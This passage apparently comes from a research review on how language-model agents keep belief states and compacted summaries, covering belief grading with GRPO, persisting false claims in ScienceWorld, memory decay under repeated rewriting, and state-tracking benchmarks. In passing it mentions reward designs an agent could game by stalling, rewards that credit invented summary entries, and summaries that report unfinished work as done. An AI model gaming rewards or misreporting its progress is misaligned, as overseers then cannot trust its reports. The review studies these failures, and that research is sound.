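2. For each of these updates, the model receives the same old belief, action and feedback again and writes a second candidate.
3. A grader scores both candidates.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring candidate more likely and the other less likely.

The last step uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares outputs produced from the same input. With $r_i$ for the grade of candidate $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ for the mean and standard deviation of the two grades, the training signal is

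$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If one candidate scores 1 and the other 0, the signals are equal and opposite. If both get the same grade, neither differs from the mean and the pair has no effect. The agent also receives the ordinary game reward, which Lidayan and colleagues keep separate from the grades. If they added the grades to the game reward, the agent could earn more by playing slowly and writing more belief states.

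In Combination Lock, a program computes from the real guesses and feedback which characters are still possible in each position. Another language model converts the agent's belief into the same format. The grade is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. Grading stops after the first wrong belief in a game, so the training does not penalize later beliefs for an error they inherited. A similar grader for Mastermind would have given R1's update a 0. The correct lists are 1, 2 or 3 for the third position and 7 or 8 for the fourth, but R1 left out the 1 and the 8.

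Qwen2.5-7B was trained this way on codes made of digits and tested on codes made of letters. It started well behind the agents that could read the full history, but belief grading closed the gap. Training without belief grading also raised its success rate quickly, but the agent trained with it needed fewer guesses to find the code.

The other test of belief grading was collaborative coding. The agent has to write a Python function from a vague request and can ask a simulated user up to ten questions before submitting the code. Grading cut the gap with the full-history agent from 21% to 8%. Results in an earlier version of the paper suggest that grading mainly speeds up learning. After 50 training steps, the graded agent's code passed 45.6% of the hidden tests and the ungraded agent's 38.4%. After 100 steps, the figures were 45.8% and 46.6%, against 52.6% for an agent with the full history.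 Each belief-based agent was trained only twice and the full-history agent once, so small differences are weak evidence.

Unlike the guessing games, this task lets the agent decide when to finish. Before any training, the agent that worked from beliefs asked about six questions before submitting, while the agent with the full history asked 2.8. Writing beliefs therefore made the agent stop later, although both agents solved about the same share of tasks.

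Some of the gap can close without grades. In a third task, the trained model had to answer up to 16 questions by searching a collection of documents. With 16 questions, it got an average of 3.44 right when working from its beliefs, which used about a ninth of the memory, and 3.63 when working from the full history. A correct score still doesn't guarantee faithful notes. One agent, which was also trained to keep its beliefs short, had to compare the building at 200 West Street with one at 888 7th Avenue, but its belief state compared 888 7th Avenue with a building at 110 West 7th Street.

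### What a grader needs to know

The Combination Lock grader works because a program can derive the correct belief from the history. No such program exists for a conversation about code. For that task, Lidayan and colleagues measure how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation $o$ from the old summary $m$, the action $a$ and the new summary $m'$. By Bayes' rule, this score has two parts:

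$$\log \pi(o \mid m, a, m') = \log \pi(m' \mid m, a, o) - \log \pi(m' \mid m, a) + \text{const}$$

The first part of the score is high when the new summary follows naturally from the observation. Subtracting the second part favours text that the model could not have predicted without the observation. The grader needs no correct answer, and it discourages the agent from leaving out new information. It does less to prevent invented events, because the score depends only on the latest observation. A summary that records this observation well but adds false feedback from an earlier turn could still get a good grade.

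Other researchers grade beliefs against the true state. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write beliefs and another to act on them in text games. Each statement in the belief carries one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a judge model rewards statements whose content and label agree with the state of the game. Other rewards cover, among other things, whether each update is consistent with the new observation. Average success was 72.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 58.3% and 74.0% for agents trained to choose actions directly, without written beliefs. In cooking games, though, the larger model did worse with beliefs, at 69.0% against 75.5% without them.

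A grader of this kind needs access to the simulator, and an entry can be true without being faithful to the evidence. If R1 had written after guessing 4517 that the secret was certainly 4518, the entry would have been true but unsupported, because two other codes fitted the evidence equally well. The Combination Lock method would mark this entry wrong, but a comparison with the true state alone would reward it. This is a reason to grade the consistency of updates as well, as Singh and colleagues do.

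Rewarding certainty requires neither a simulator nor a correct answer. Liu and colleagues also used their measure without any training. They ran a task five times and kept the run whose summaries left the model least uncertain, which improved accuracy. However, a reward for certainty could favour a false belief state such as R1's, which leaves two codes possible, over the correct one, which leaves three.

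Some developers use no grader for the summaries. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model to summarize its own context when it reaches a set length. Every summary in a run receives the same reward as the finished task. On Cursor's own coding benchmark, this halved the performance loss from compaction compared with a carefully written summarization prompt, and the summaries shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 1,000. The reward depends only on whether the task succeeded, so an invented entry in a successful run earns the same reward as a supported one.

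## A false claim about a pot that outlasted contrary observations

When R1 misremembered its Mastermind feedback, its notes no longer contained the evidence that could have exposed the error. An agent can also keep a false entry while the contrary evidence is in front of it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces such an entry through one run of the science game ScienceWorld. The agent's summary included the false claim that an unknown substance was in a metal pot, and the claim remained through several updates even though the game kept reporting that the pot was empty. The run is evidence that false entries can last, but it does not show how this one arose or whether it made the agent stop early.

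### Two false claims and one observation

The agent follows a design from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026). One language model divides the task into subtasks, chooses the actions, and rewrites a short progress summary after each action. The summary starts blank with every new subtask. The update follows the rule Lidayan and colleagues used, but applies it to the subtask instead of the whole task. Unlike their agent, this one reads the latest observation as well as the summary when it chooses an action.

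In the first update that Choi and colleagues print, the old summary falsely places the agent in the bathroom and an unknown substance in the pot. In the new observation, the agent is in the kitchen and the pot is empty. The model corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. Choi and colleagues don't explain why it corrected only one claim even though the observation contradicted both. Perhaps the name of the room stood out, while the pot was one item in a long list of objects.

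The agent stayed in the kitchen and the pot stayed empty for the rest of the excerpt. The pot claim lasted through further observations of an empty pot, then became too vague to count as right or wrong, and finally disappeared. The summary never recorded that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the location claim became false again after its correction. The run therefore contains examples of three different things that can happen to a false claim:

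| Term | Meaning | Example from the run |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A false claim continues from one summary to the next | The unknown substance in the pot |
| Recurrence | A false claim returns after a correct one has replaced it | The agent's location |
| Omission | A claim disappears without a correct one taking its place | The pot's contents, at the end |

Choi and colleagues call the persistence of false claims "self-consistency bias", because successive summaries are consistent with each other but not with the environment. They distinguish omitting a false claim from correcting it, because an agent that forgets everything would also lose its false claims. Once a summary omits the pot, it can't mislead the agent about it, but it also doesn't help if the agent needs an empty pot.

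The researchers chose this run afterwards, from an agent trained without any of their proposed improvements, so it can't show how common such errors are. The pot claim is already in the summary when the excerpt begins, so the agent may have invented it, or it may be left over from a time when the pot did contain something.

With each action, the model also indicates whether the current subtask is finished, and Zhen and colleagues list ending subtasks too early among the design's limitations. A summary that wrongly recorded a step as done could contribute to this, but neither paper tests whether it does.

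Experiments with planted errors give firmer evidence that false entries cause later mistakes, although the experiments used chat assistants. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) changed or removed facts in an assistant's memory and compared this with edits that only reordered sentences. The planted errors turned 267 correct answers wrong. Restoring only the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them. Most of the rest changed by chance or also went wrong after the harmless edits. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) finds that errors persist over several turns of a conversation, mainly through updates to the memory.

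### How errors and corrections add up

The share of summaries that contain a false entry depends on how often the model makes an error and how often it corrects one. The following calculation uses invented rates to illustrate this. Suppose that a subgoal remains unfinished throughout. At each update, the model falsely marks it as done with probability $e$ and corrects an existing false mark with probability $c$. If $q_t$ is the share of runs with a false mark after $t$ updates, then

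$$q_{t+1} = (1-c)\,q_t + e\,(1-q_t)$$

The share stops changing when new errors balance corrections, which happens at

$$q_\infty = \frac{e}{e+c}$$

Starting from a correct summary, the share after $t$ updates is $q_\infty\,[1-(1-e-c)^t]$. The table shows the results for an error probability of 1%.

| Probability of correction per update | After 10 updates | After 50 updates | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
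| 20% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 8.8% | 26.1% | 33.3% |
| 0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 100% |

Reducing the correction rate from 20% to 2% makes a false mark last 50 updates on average instead of five. False marks therefore become seven times as common in the long run, even though the model invents them no more often.

Real rates would vary. The model is unlikely to correct a mark until an observation bears on that subgoal, and the pot run shows that even then it may not. The formula also does not account for omission.

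Correction also helps only if the agent is still working when it comes. If the agent stops as soon as its summary marks the last subgoal as done, the correction rate makes no difference. With these numbers, 39.5% of such agents would wrongly stop within 50 updates if the subgoal was still unfinished.

A summary can also remain unreliable even when each error is short-lived. Min and Chen (2026) found in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* that, in app tasks, the summarizing model writes most unsupported plans anew at each compaction.

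### Training the model to write better updates

Choi and colleagues tested four training signals that might make a summary more reliable. Their agents first learn by imitating expert runs, for which a DeepSeek model wrote reference summaries. During this training, the agent's model reads the inputs to a summary update and then the reference summary. The extra signals act on $h_t$, the model's internal representation at the end of that text.

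The most successful signal was reward prediction. A small added network, $\hat r$, has to predict a label $y_t$ from the representation. The label is 1 if the last action completed the subtask, −1 if the action was invalid and 0 otherwise. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(\hat r(h_t),\, y_t)\,]$$

where $\ell$ grows with the size of the prediction error. If a finished and an unfinished subtask produced the same internal representation, the network could not predict both labels correctly. Training therefore pushes the model to represent the difference, which is the distinction an agent needs when it decides whether to stop.

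A second signal reduces sensitivity to the incoming summary. The training software alters the old summary by deleting a sentence, swapping an object or location, or inserting a statement, for example about a completed action. It leaves the other inputs unchanged and calculates

$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert q_t - \tilde q_t \rVert}{\lVert \phi(p_{t-1}) - \phi(\tilde p_{t-1}) \rVert + \delta}, \qquad L_{\text{stability}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\max(0,\, \rho_t - 1)^2]$$

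Here $p_{t-1}$ is the old summary, $q_t$ is a vector computed from $h_t$, and the tilde marks the altered version. A fixed text encoder, $\phi$, measures how different the two summaries are in meaning, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty applies when the alteration changes the model's representation more than it changes the summary.

The reasoning is that if every update shrank the difference between two summaries, the effect of an early error would fade. But the penalty does not require the difference to shrink, because it is zero when the ratio is exactly one. A model could also lower the penalty by relying less on its summary, but it would then lose true entries along with false ones.

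One of the other two signals trains the model to predict the next observation and summary, and the other trains it to match the meaning of the reference summary. The table gives results on unseen tasks after imitation training. The ScienceWorld figures are average scores with credit for partial completion, and the ALFWorld figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Training | ScienceWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-2B |
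|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45.2 | 92.5 | 94.0 |
| With reward prediction | 49.0 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| With reduced sensitivity | 48.6 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| With prediction of the next step | 44.5 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| With matching of the reference | 40.9 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| With all four | 47.7 | 91.8 | 93.3 |

Reward prediction gave the best score in every column, but the differences in ALFWorld were small. It beat imitation alone by four of 134 tasks with the larger model and three with the smaller one. The experiments used only one random seed. On ScienceWorld tasks of the kind seen in training, the gain was only one point. After further reinforcement learning, the gap on unseen ScienceWorld tasks widened to 8.4 points (50.5 against 42.1).

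The comparison's baseline is also weak. Zhen and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model they trained scored 61.8 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, higher than any ScienceWorld score in *KEEPER*. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from compensating for a less successful training run.

### Why better scores do not prove fewer false claims

Choi and colleagues did not count false claims under the different training methods, and a higher score could have causes other than fewer false claims. The summary and the actions come from the same model parameters, so reward prediction could improve the choice of actions without making the summaries more accurate. The agent also sees the latest observation when it acts, so it may use the pot correctly despite the false entry.

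In training, the extra signals act on the model's representation after it has read a reference summary, but during play the agent has to write the summary itself. Even if its representation distinguishes finished from unfinished subtasks, the summary may not. A direct test would compare many runs from each training method and count how many false claims and true facts persist in the summaries.

Other training methods score the written text, as Lidayan and colleagues do with belief grading. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) includes a comparison method in which a judge model checks whether each new belief incorporates the newest observation and whether its claims are true. In the pot run, such a judge could have penalized the summary at the first update if it detected the contradiction that the agent's model missed.

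### Keeping several conclusions open

A false entry can also last because it stops the agent from looking for evidence against it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to an online service repeatedly time out. The agent records in its memory that the service has failed, so it avoids the service and never finds out when the service is working again. The paper's system, BeliefMem, keeps several possible conclusions, such as a permanent failure and a temporary limit on requests, with a probability for each.

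A language model extracts the conclusions from each observation and rates the strength of the evidence, $\Delta$, between 0 and 1. A new conclusion starts with a probability $p$ between 0.7 and 0.9. Further support raises it according to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\bigr)$$

For example, with $p = 0.7$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the new value is 0.85. Values are capped at 0.99, so no entry becomes certain. If an observation supports a rival conclusion about the same matter, the system lowers the old conclusion's probability to 0.25 and archives the previous value. The agent sees the competing conclusions with their probabilities. These probabilities are the model's own confidence scores, and those for rival conclusions need not add to one.

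Observing an empty pot should add the claim "the pot is empty" and lower the probability of the claim about the unknown substance to 0.25. But the language model first has to infer this from the observation. If it overlooks the empty pot, as the ScienceWorld agent apparently did, the false claim keeps its high probability.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem in ALFWorld with the model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. With BeliefMem, the agent completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% with ReadAgent, the best rival memory system, and 22.4% without memory. When the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion on each matter, success fell to 28.7%. When they kept all the conclusions but hid the probabilities, it fell only to 51.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the alternative conclusions, and less from their probabilities.

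These results call for caution. The version with single conclusions did worse than several rival systems that also store single conclusions, so something other than the missing alternatives may have hurt it. The 59.9% is the best result from six memory sizes, and at three of the others BeliefMem scored below ReadAgent. On LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem's lead was small. With GPT-4o-mini, its average score for word overlap with the correct answers was 42.4, against a published 41.0 for the rival system Mem0.

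The ALFWorld comparison provides little evidence about correction during a run, because the researchers built the memory from expert runs before testing began. Liao and colleagues tested correction directly in a separate experiment. They took 102 badly misleading entries and updated the memory ten times for each, with a random mixture of valid and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice the share that a memory with single conclusions did, and its corrections took 4.75 updates on average. An entry counted as corrected when the right conclusion ranked above the false one in a memory search, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would then have acted correctly.

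### Hundreds of rewrites

Even a low rate of invented entries matters when an agent updates its memory hundreds of times. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) had agents read long conversations about shared expenses, record who had paid for what, and work out who owed whom. One agent recorded that Alice had bought Bob a sandwich for 15 euros, but the data contained neither such a payment nor the word "sandwich". Other agents recorded one payment twice or merged two payments into one.

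The researchers conclude that invented memories are rare in normal use but more common over hundreds of consecutive updates, though they give no rate. They attribute the failures in the expense tasks to the length of the conversations, not to an unusual tendency to invent memories. An agent with a hypothetical 1% error rate per message would have a 92% chance of making at least one error in 250 messages. A single missing or imaginary payment usually makes the final settlement wrong. On the longest expense tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of nine models, with 16% of its answers correct, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got none right.

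Rewriting can also damage a memory that starts out correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied stored lessons, which are general advice drawn from completed tasks. They took 19 coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating them after each puzzle, and tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in view. By the tenth round, its accuracy had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

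The starting figure of 100% partly reflects the choice of puzzles. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten repetitions, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% on average without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates, and 38.5% after ten. Its performance still declined, but by less.

In the web version of *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang shows a lesson before and after such rewriting. The task was to recolour the largest object in a grid. GPT-5-mini's first version of the lesson mentioned "max size". By round 50, the lesson was still true, but it referred only to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell that the attribute was size.

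To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could see and change during an update. They ran this comparison with GPT-5.4 on a long series of puzzles:

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read and rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Read old lessons and add new ones | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
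| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues found that forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and that hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. These figures suggest that reading the old lessons did more damage than rewriting, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. This fits the idea that errors in a memory influence what the model writes next, which can also let a false claim like the one about the pot persist.

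Stronger models also declined. In a test where a coding agent had full control of its own memory, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about summaries of a task in progress. A lesson has to apply to new tasks, so it can fail by becoming too general even if it contains no false events. During a task, the model also makes new observations of the things its progress summary describes, so it has more chances to correct the summary.

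Deleting a false lesson may not remove its influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a lesson can shape an agent's actions, and how a model that later processes the log of those actions can derive the same false lesson again. They found links between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with this process but do not prove it. Their system keeps the logs, but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In ALFWorld with Llama-4-Scout, it completed 54.7% of tasks, compared with 42.7% for an agent that stored its lessons. An error can still return in this system because the logs include actions influenced by earlier guidance.

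## The same worlds given to weaker and stronger models

Many of the false entries described so far came from small or older models, so better models may not make them. Testing this requires giving several models the same world and checking their answers with a program that has the correct ones. A "weaker" model can be smaller, older, or one that answers without written reasoning. Size and reasoning both matter, though not on every task, and age alone explains little. Even recent models fail to track some kinds of change over long inputs. The experiments show how a false entry could arise, but none of them tests whether one makes an agent stop early.

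### Worlds with known answers

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models against a reference world, a complete record of a world's state and rules. It separately controls how much of that world the model sees and which source the model should trust when two disagree. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is false in the reference world. A program computes the right answers for small maps and chess positions. For records of terminal sessions, a language model wrote the questions and answers from logged file changes.

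In one map level, the model reads that it moved a grey boulder, found a grey key underneath, picked up the key and later opened a locked grey door with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-5.5 all remembered what was under the boulder. But when asked why they had been able to open the door, GPT-4o answered that it had pushed the boulder, and o3-mini answered that the door was unlocked. Only GPT-5.5 named the key. The two weaker models had kept picking up the key in memory but still gave a false reason for being able to open the door.

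The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for five OpenAI models. Memory questions require the model to follow something across several observations. Causal questions ask why something happened or what an action would lead to.

| Model | Maps, all questions | Maps, memory | Maps, causal | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
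| o3-mini, with reasoning | 8.1 | 4.9 | 23.8 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 62.9 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning | 21.5 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 60.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 39.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 | 51.8 |

The weakest model answered memory questions incorrectly about seven times as often as GPT-5.5. The models did about equally well on the causal questions, with GPT-5.4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. Some of these levels depend on whether an effect lasts, such as whether a gate stays open after its trigger is gone. A model that guesses wrong could record a gate as open when it has since closed.

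### Smaller and older models

The two GPT-4o models come from the same generation, and the smaller one made more than twice as many errors on the maps. This supports taking "weaker" to mean smaller. It is harder to take it to mean older, because GPT-5.4-mini is much newer than GPT-4o and still did worse on the maps and in the terminal.

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they gave 12 models household tasks that did not fit the scene. Each model read a task and a list of the objects present, then wrote the goals a robot should reach. In some versions, the task mentioned an extra object that was not there. In others, the researchers replaced the scene with an unrelated one, so everything the task needed was missing and the right response was to set no goals. The table shows how often the models' goals included the absent objects in VirtualHome,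 the harder of two simulators.

| Model | One extra object absent | All needed objects absent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.2% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 5.2% | 47.1% |

The larger Llama model was much better than the smaller one at ignoring a stray object, but almost as likely to invent objects for an impossible task. The older Gemini model did better than the newer one on impossible tasks, and the newer one did worse on them with reasoning than without. Some models avoided inventing objects but still planned badly. For example, when the task was to turn on a washing machine that was not there, one model set the goal of turning on the shower.

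Chakraborty and colleagues also told three of the smaller models which objects they had invented and asked for a revision. For Llama-3-8B, the rate on impossible tasks fell from 66.5% to 25.4%. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, and they were writing goals rather than records of past events.

### With and without written reasoning

Reasoning made the largest difference in chess. In the memory questions, the model gets a list of 25 to 88 moves, without the board, and has to count the pieces one side has lost. GPT-5.5 got none of these questions wrong with reasoning and 85.4% wrong without it. Across all the chess questions, its error rate was 0.3% with reasoning and 48.3% without. Reasoning also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's overall error rate, from 60.9% to 22.4%, but the model still got 75.0% of the memory questions wrong, compared with 83.3% without reasoning.

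These comparisons also reflect how many tokens each model could use. By default, models had 256 tokens for an answer, and those with reasoning had another 16,000 for thinking. In the terminal tests, Liu, Gangal and colleagues treat the gap between the two groups as an upper limit on the real difference in ability.

Size does not replace reasoning either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how many steps of a simple task a model could carry out in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, failed beyond six steps when they had to answer directly. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Those models are now dated, but the comparison separates size from reasoning, which people usually lump together when they call a model "stronger".

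On the maps, by contrast, reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, which was wrong 4.8% of the time without it and 5.0% with it. Reasoning raised the rate of causal errors in two Claude models, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus 4.6. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make up intermediate states, but they did not test this. R1 is also a reasoning model, and it invented its Mastermind feedback while reasoning.

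### Storing facts or working out the current state

A model may report a false state because it has lost a fact or because it fails to combine the facts it has. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated these possibilities with a small file system. The agent saw the starting state of every lock and had to archive every unlocked log file without ever touching a locked one. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switched the lock on a random file and announced which file, but not whether that file was now locked. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agent only had to combine the starting states with the later switches.

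Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to 1.9%, even though the software deleted that reasoning after every turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate only slightly further, to 1.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the three rates were 15.2%, 4.8% and 3.4%. Keeping earlier reasoning helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 4.6% to 1.7%.

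The researchers then took 400 saved moments per model and changed only the text just before the command. The percentages below are again the share of attempts aimed at a locked file. They are not directly comparable with the rates from the full episodes.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8% (21 of 43) | 40.4% (21 of 52) |
| Dots, as long as the reasoning | 46.6% (27 of 58) | 39.6% (21 of 53) |
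| Reasoning from another episode | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 40.0% (10 of 25) |
| Accurate table of the current state | 31.7% (32 of 101) | 15.6% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% (3 of 52) | 4.3% (2 of 46) |

The dots show that extra length alone does not help. More surprisingly, the accurate table did little to reduce mistakes by these small models when they acted without reasoning. With the table, both models could say almost perfectly which files were locked, yet they often moved files it listed as locked. They also attempted about twice as many moves, so the number of mistakes did not fall for Qwen3-8B and barely fell for Qwen3.5-9B.

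In this task, then, the mistakes came partly from failing to work out the current state, and not from failing to store facts. When asked directly about a lock that had switched since its last stated value, Qwen3-8B without reasoning tended to give the old value. But 106 of its 112 mistaken moves of log files in the full episodes involved files whose last stated value was "locked" and had not switched since, so the agent had nothing to work out and failed to apply an available fact.

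A test by Mouseli and Moayedi comes closer to a false memory entry. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, even though the history in the same prompt contradicted that reasoning. This is evidence that an agent can act on false text without checking it against the record.

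The other test used 75 histories in which an old note had correctly listed a file as unlocked before a later switch locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases when the notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With fresh reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21. All 21 errors involved files that had also switched earlier, so the agent may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a rerun, numbering the announcements cut the errors from 26 to 13, which supports this explanation.

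Reasoning helped at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 14 billion, it still lowered the rate of mistaken attempts by 11.5 percentage points. However, all the models come from one developer, and none had to work from a summary. Old reasoning could matter much more if it were the only record left.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to expect the same benefit everywhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions about long conversations wrong, even though its prompt contained every fact it needed. Two judge models agreed that 16 of these wrong answers relied on an outdated or incomplete version of the facts, though human annotators tended to find fewer such cases. In a test on 50 questions, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with reasoning turned on, but the drop could be due to chance.

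### Where stronger models still fail

In the terminal tests, GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 23.1% of questions about what the evidence could establish, compared with less than 3% of every other type. In one session, a script loaded training data only to count the examples, then saved an adapter (a small add-on to a model) without training it. The question is whether the saved file contains the results of training, and the record shows that it does not. A summary that listed the adapter as trained would report training that never happened, and the saved file would make the error look plausible.

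GPT-5.5 also relied on out-of-date text. In one map level, a river carries objects along at a fixed speed while a notice board still shows where they started. GPT-5.5 answered wrongly 10.0% of the time after six steps and 22.9% after nine. Liu, Gangal and colleagues found that models tended to use the positions on the notice board instead of calculating the new ones.

In tests from later in 2026, larger models gained more from extra reasoning. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. The model has to say, for instance, whether the system can get stuck or how many different states it can reach in a few steps. On the hardest level, guessing would score about 25%. At medium reasoning effort, the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) scored 31.3%, 25.3% and 24.6%. At the highest effort tested, they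 scored 77.8%, 50.7% and 34.4%, so even Sol, the strongest, missed more than a fifth of the questions.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests models with StateBench, which asks for the final values of several variables after between eight and 64,000 updates. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when a value was set once or overwritten with a new one. When the new value depended on the old one, as in adding five to a number, or when two variables swapped values, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

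When an agent picks up an object in ALFWorld, the game's reply gives the new state, so the agent can overwrite its old entry without relying on it. To track a lock that switches without showing its new value, or a running total of shared expenses, the agent has to update the previous value, and one missed update can make every later value wrong. Strong models are therefore more likely to keep a correct inventory than a correct count over a long run, unless a program does the counting.

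## What summaries add and weaken in agents that use apps

An agent that works in apps can usually look up a fact it has forgotten, such as a balance or a message, so a poor summary should do less harm there than in a task where the notes are the only record. But Min and Chen found that summaries contained instructions no app had supplied, and that agents carried out those instructions. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found that agents working from summaries were worse at recognising when a task was finished. The two studies are not independent, because they have the same lead researcher and use the same test environment, AppWorld. They show how unsupported entries arise and that agents act on them. Their evidence on stopping concerns agents that stop late.

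### AppWorld and the OpenClaw summary

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with data for about 100 fictitious users. The agent acts for one of these users by writing short pieces of Python code that call the apps' programming interfaces (APIs). The environment runs the code and returns the output. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes a task in which the agent has to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 22 followers. *TabAgent* (2026) reports an average of 42.5 API calls per task in the standard test set.

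The agent ends a task itself by calling the function "complete_task". It passes an answer if the task requires one, and can declare that it has failed. As *ProST* (2025) explains, a program then checks the final contents of the apps' databases against conditions written for that task. Because of these checks, which also detect unwanted changes elsewhere, an agent gets no credit for falsely claiming success.

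OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, starts a compaction when the previous summary and the history since then exceed a set length. A model rewrites both into a new summary. The agent continues from this summary, the latest action and its result, and the fixed instructions, which include the user's task in the user's original words.

Most of the experiments used a limit of 4,096 tokens, far below what the models can read, so that compaction would occur during ordinary tasks. The two studies used different OpenClaw prompts, so their results are not directly comparable. The prompt in the earlier study, by Min, Wu and colleagues, instructs the model to preserve all existing information, while the one Min and Chen used instructs it to remove stale details.

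### Plans among the facts

Many compaction prompts call for more than a record of events. Min and Chen collected 29 of them from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems, and 21 called for decisions or next steps. The prompt in OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, includes the item "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". The summarizing model has to judge how much of the task is done and plan the rest. The agent then reads this plan alongside recorded facts, without labels distinguishing the two. The survey excludes products with unpublished prompts, including Claude Code.

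Min and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 AppWorld tasks, which produced 667 summaries. They checked each entry with Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. An entry counted as supported if it contained information from an app's output or from the previous summary.

| Part of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
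| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The model copied names, numbers and addresses reliably, and most of the unsupported text was about what to do next. In a sample of 298 decisions and to-dos, other language models judged unsupported entries correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%). An entry counted as correct if following it would not violate any of the task's checks.

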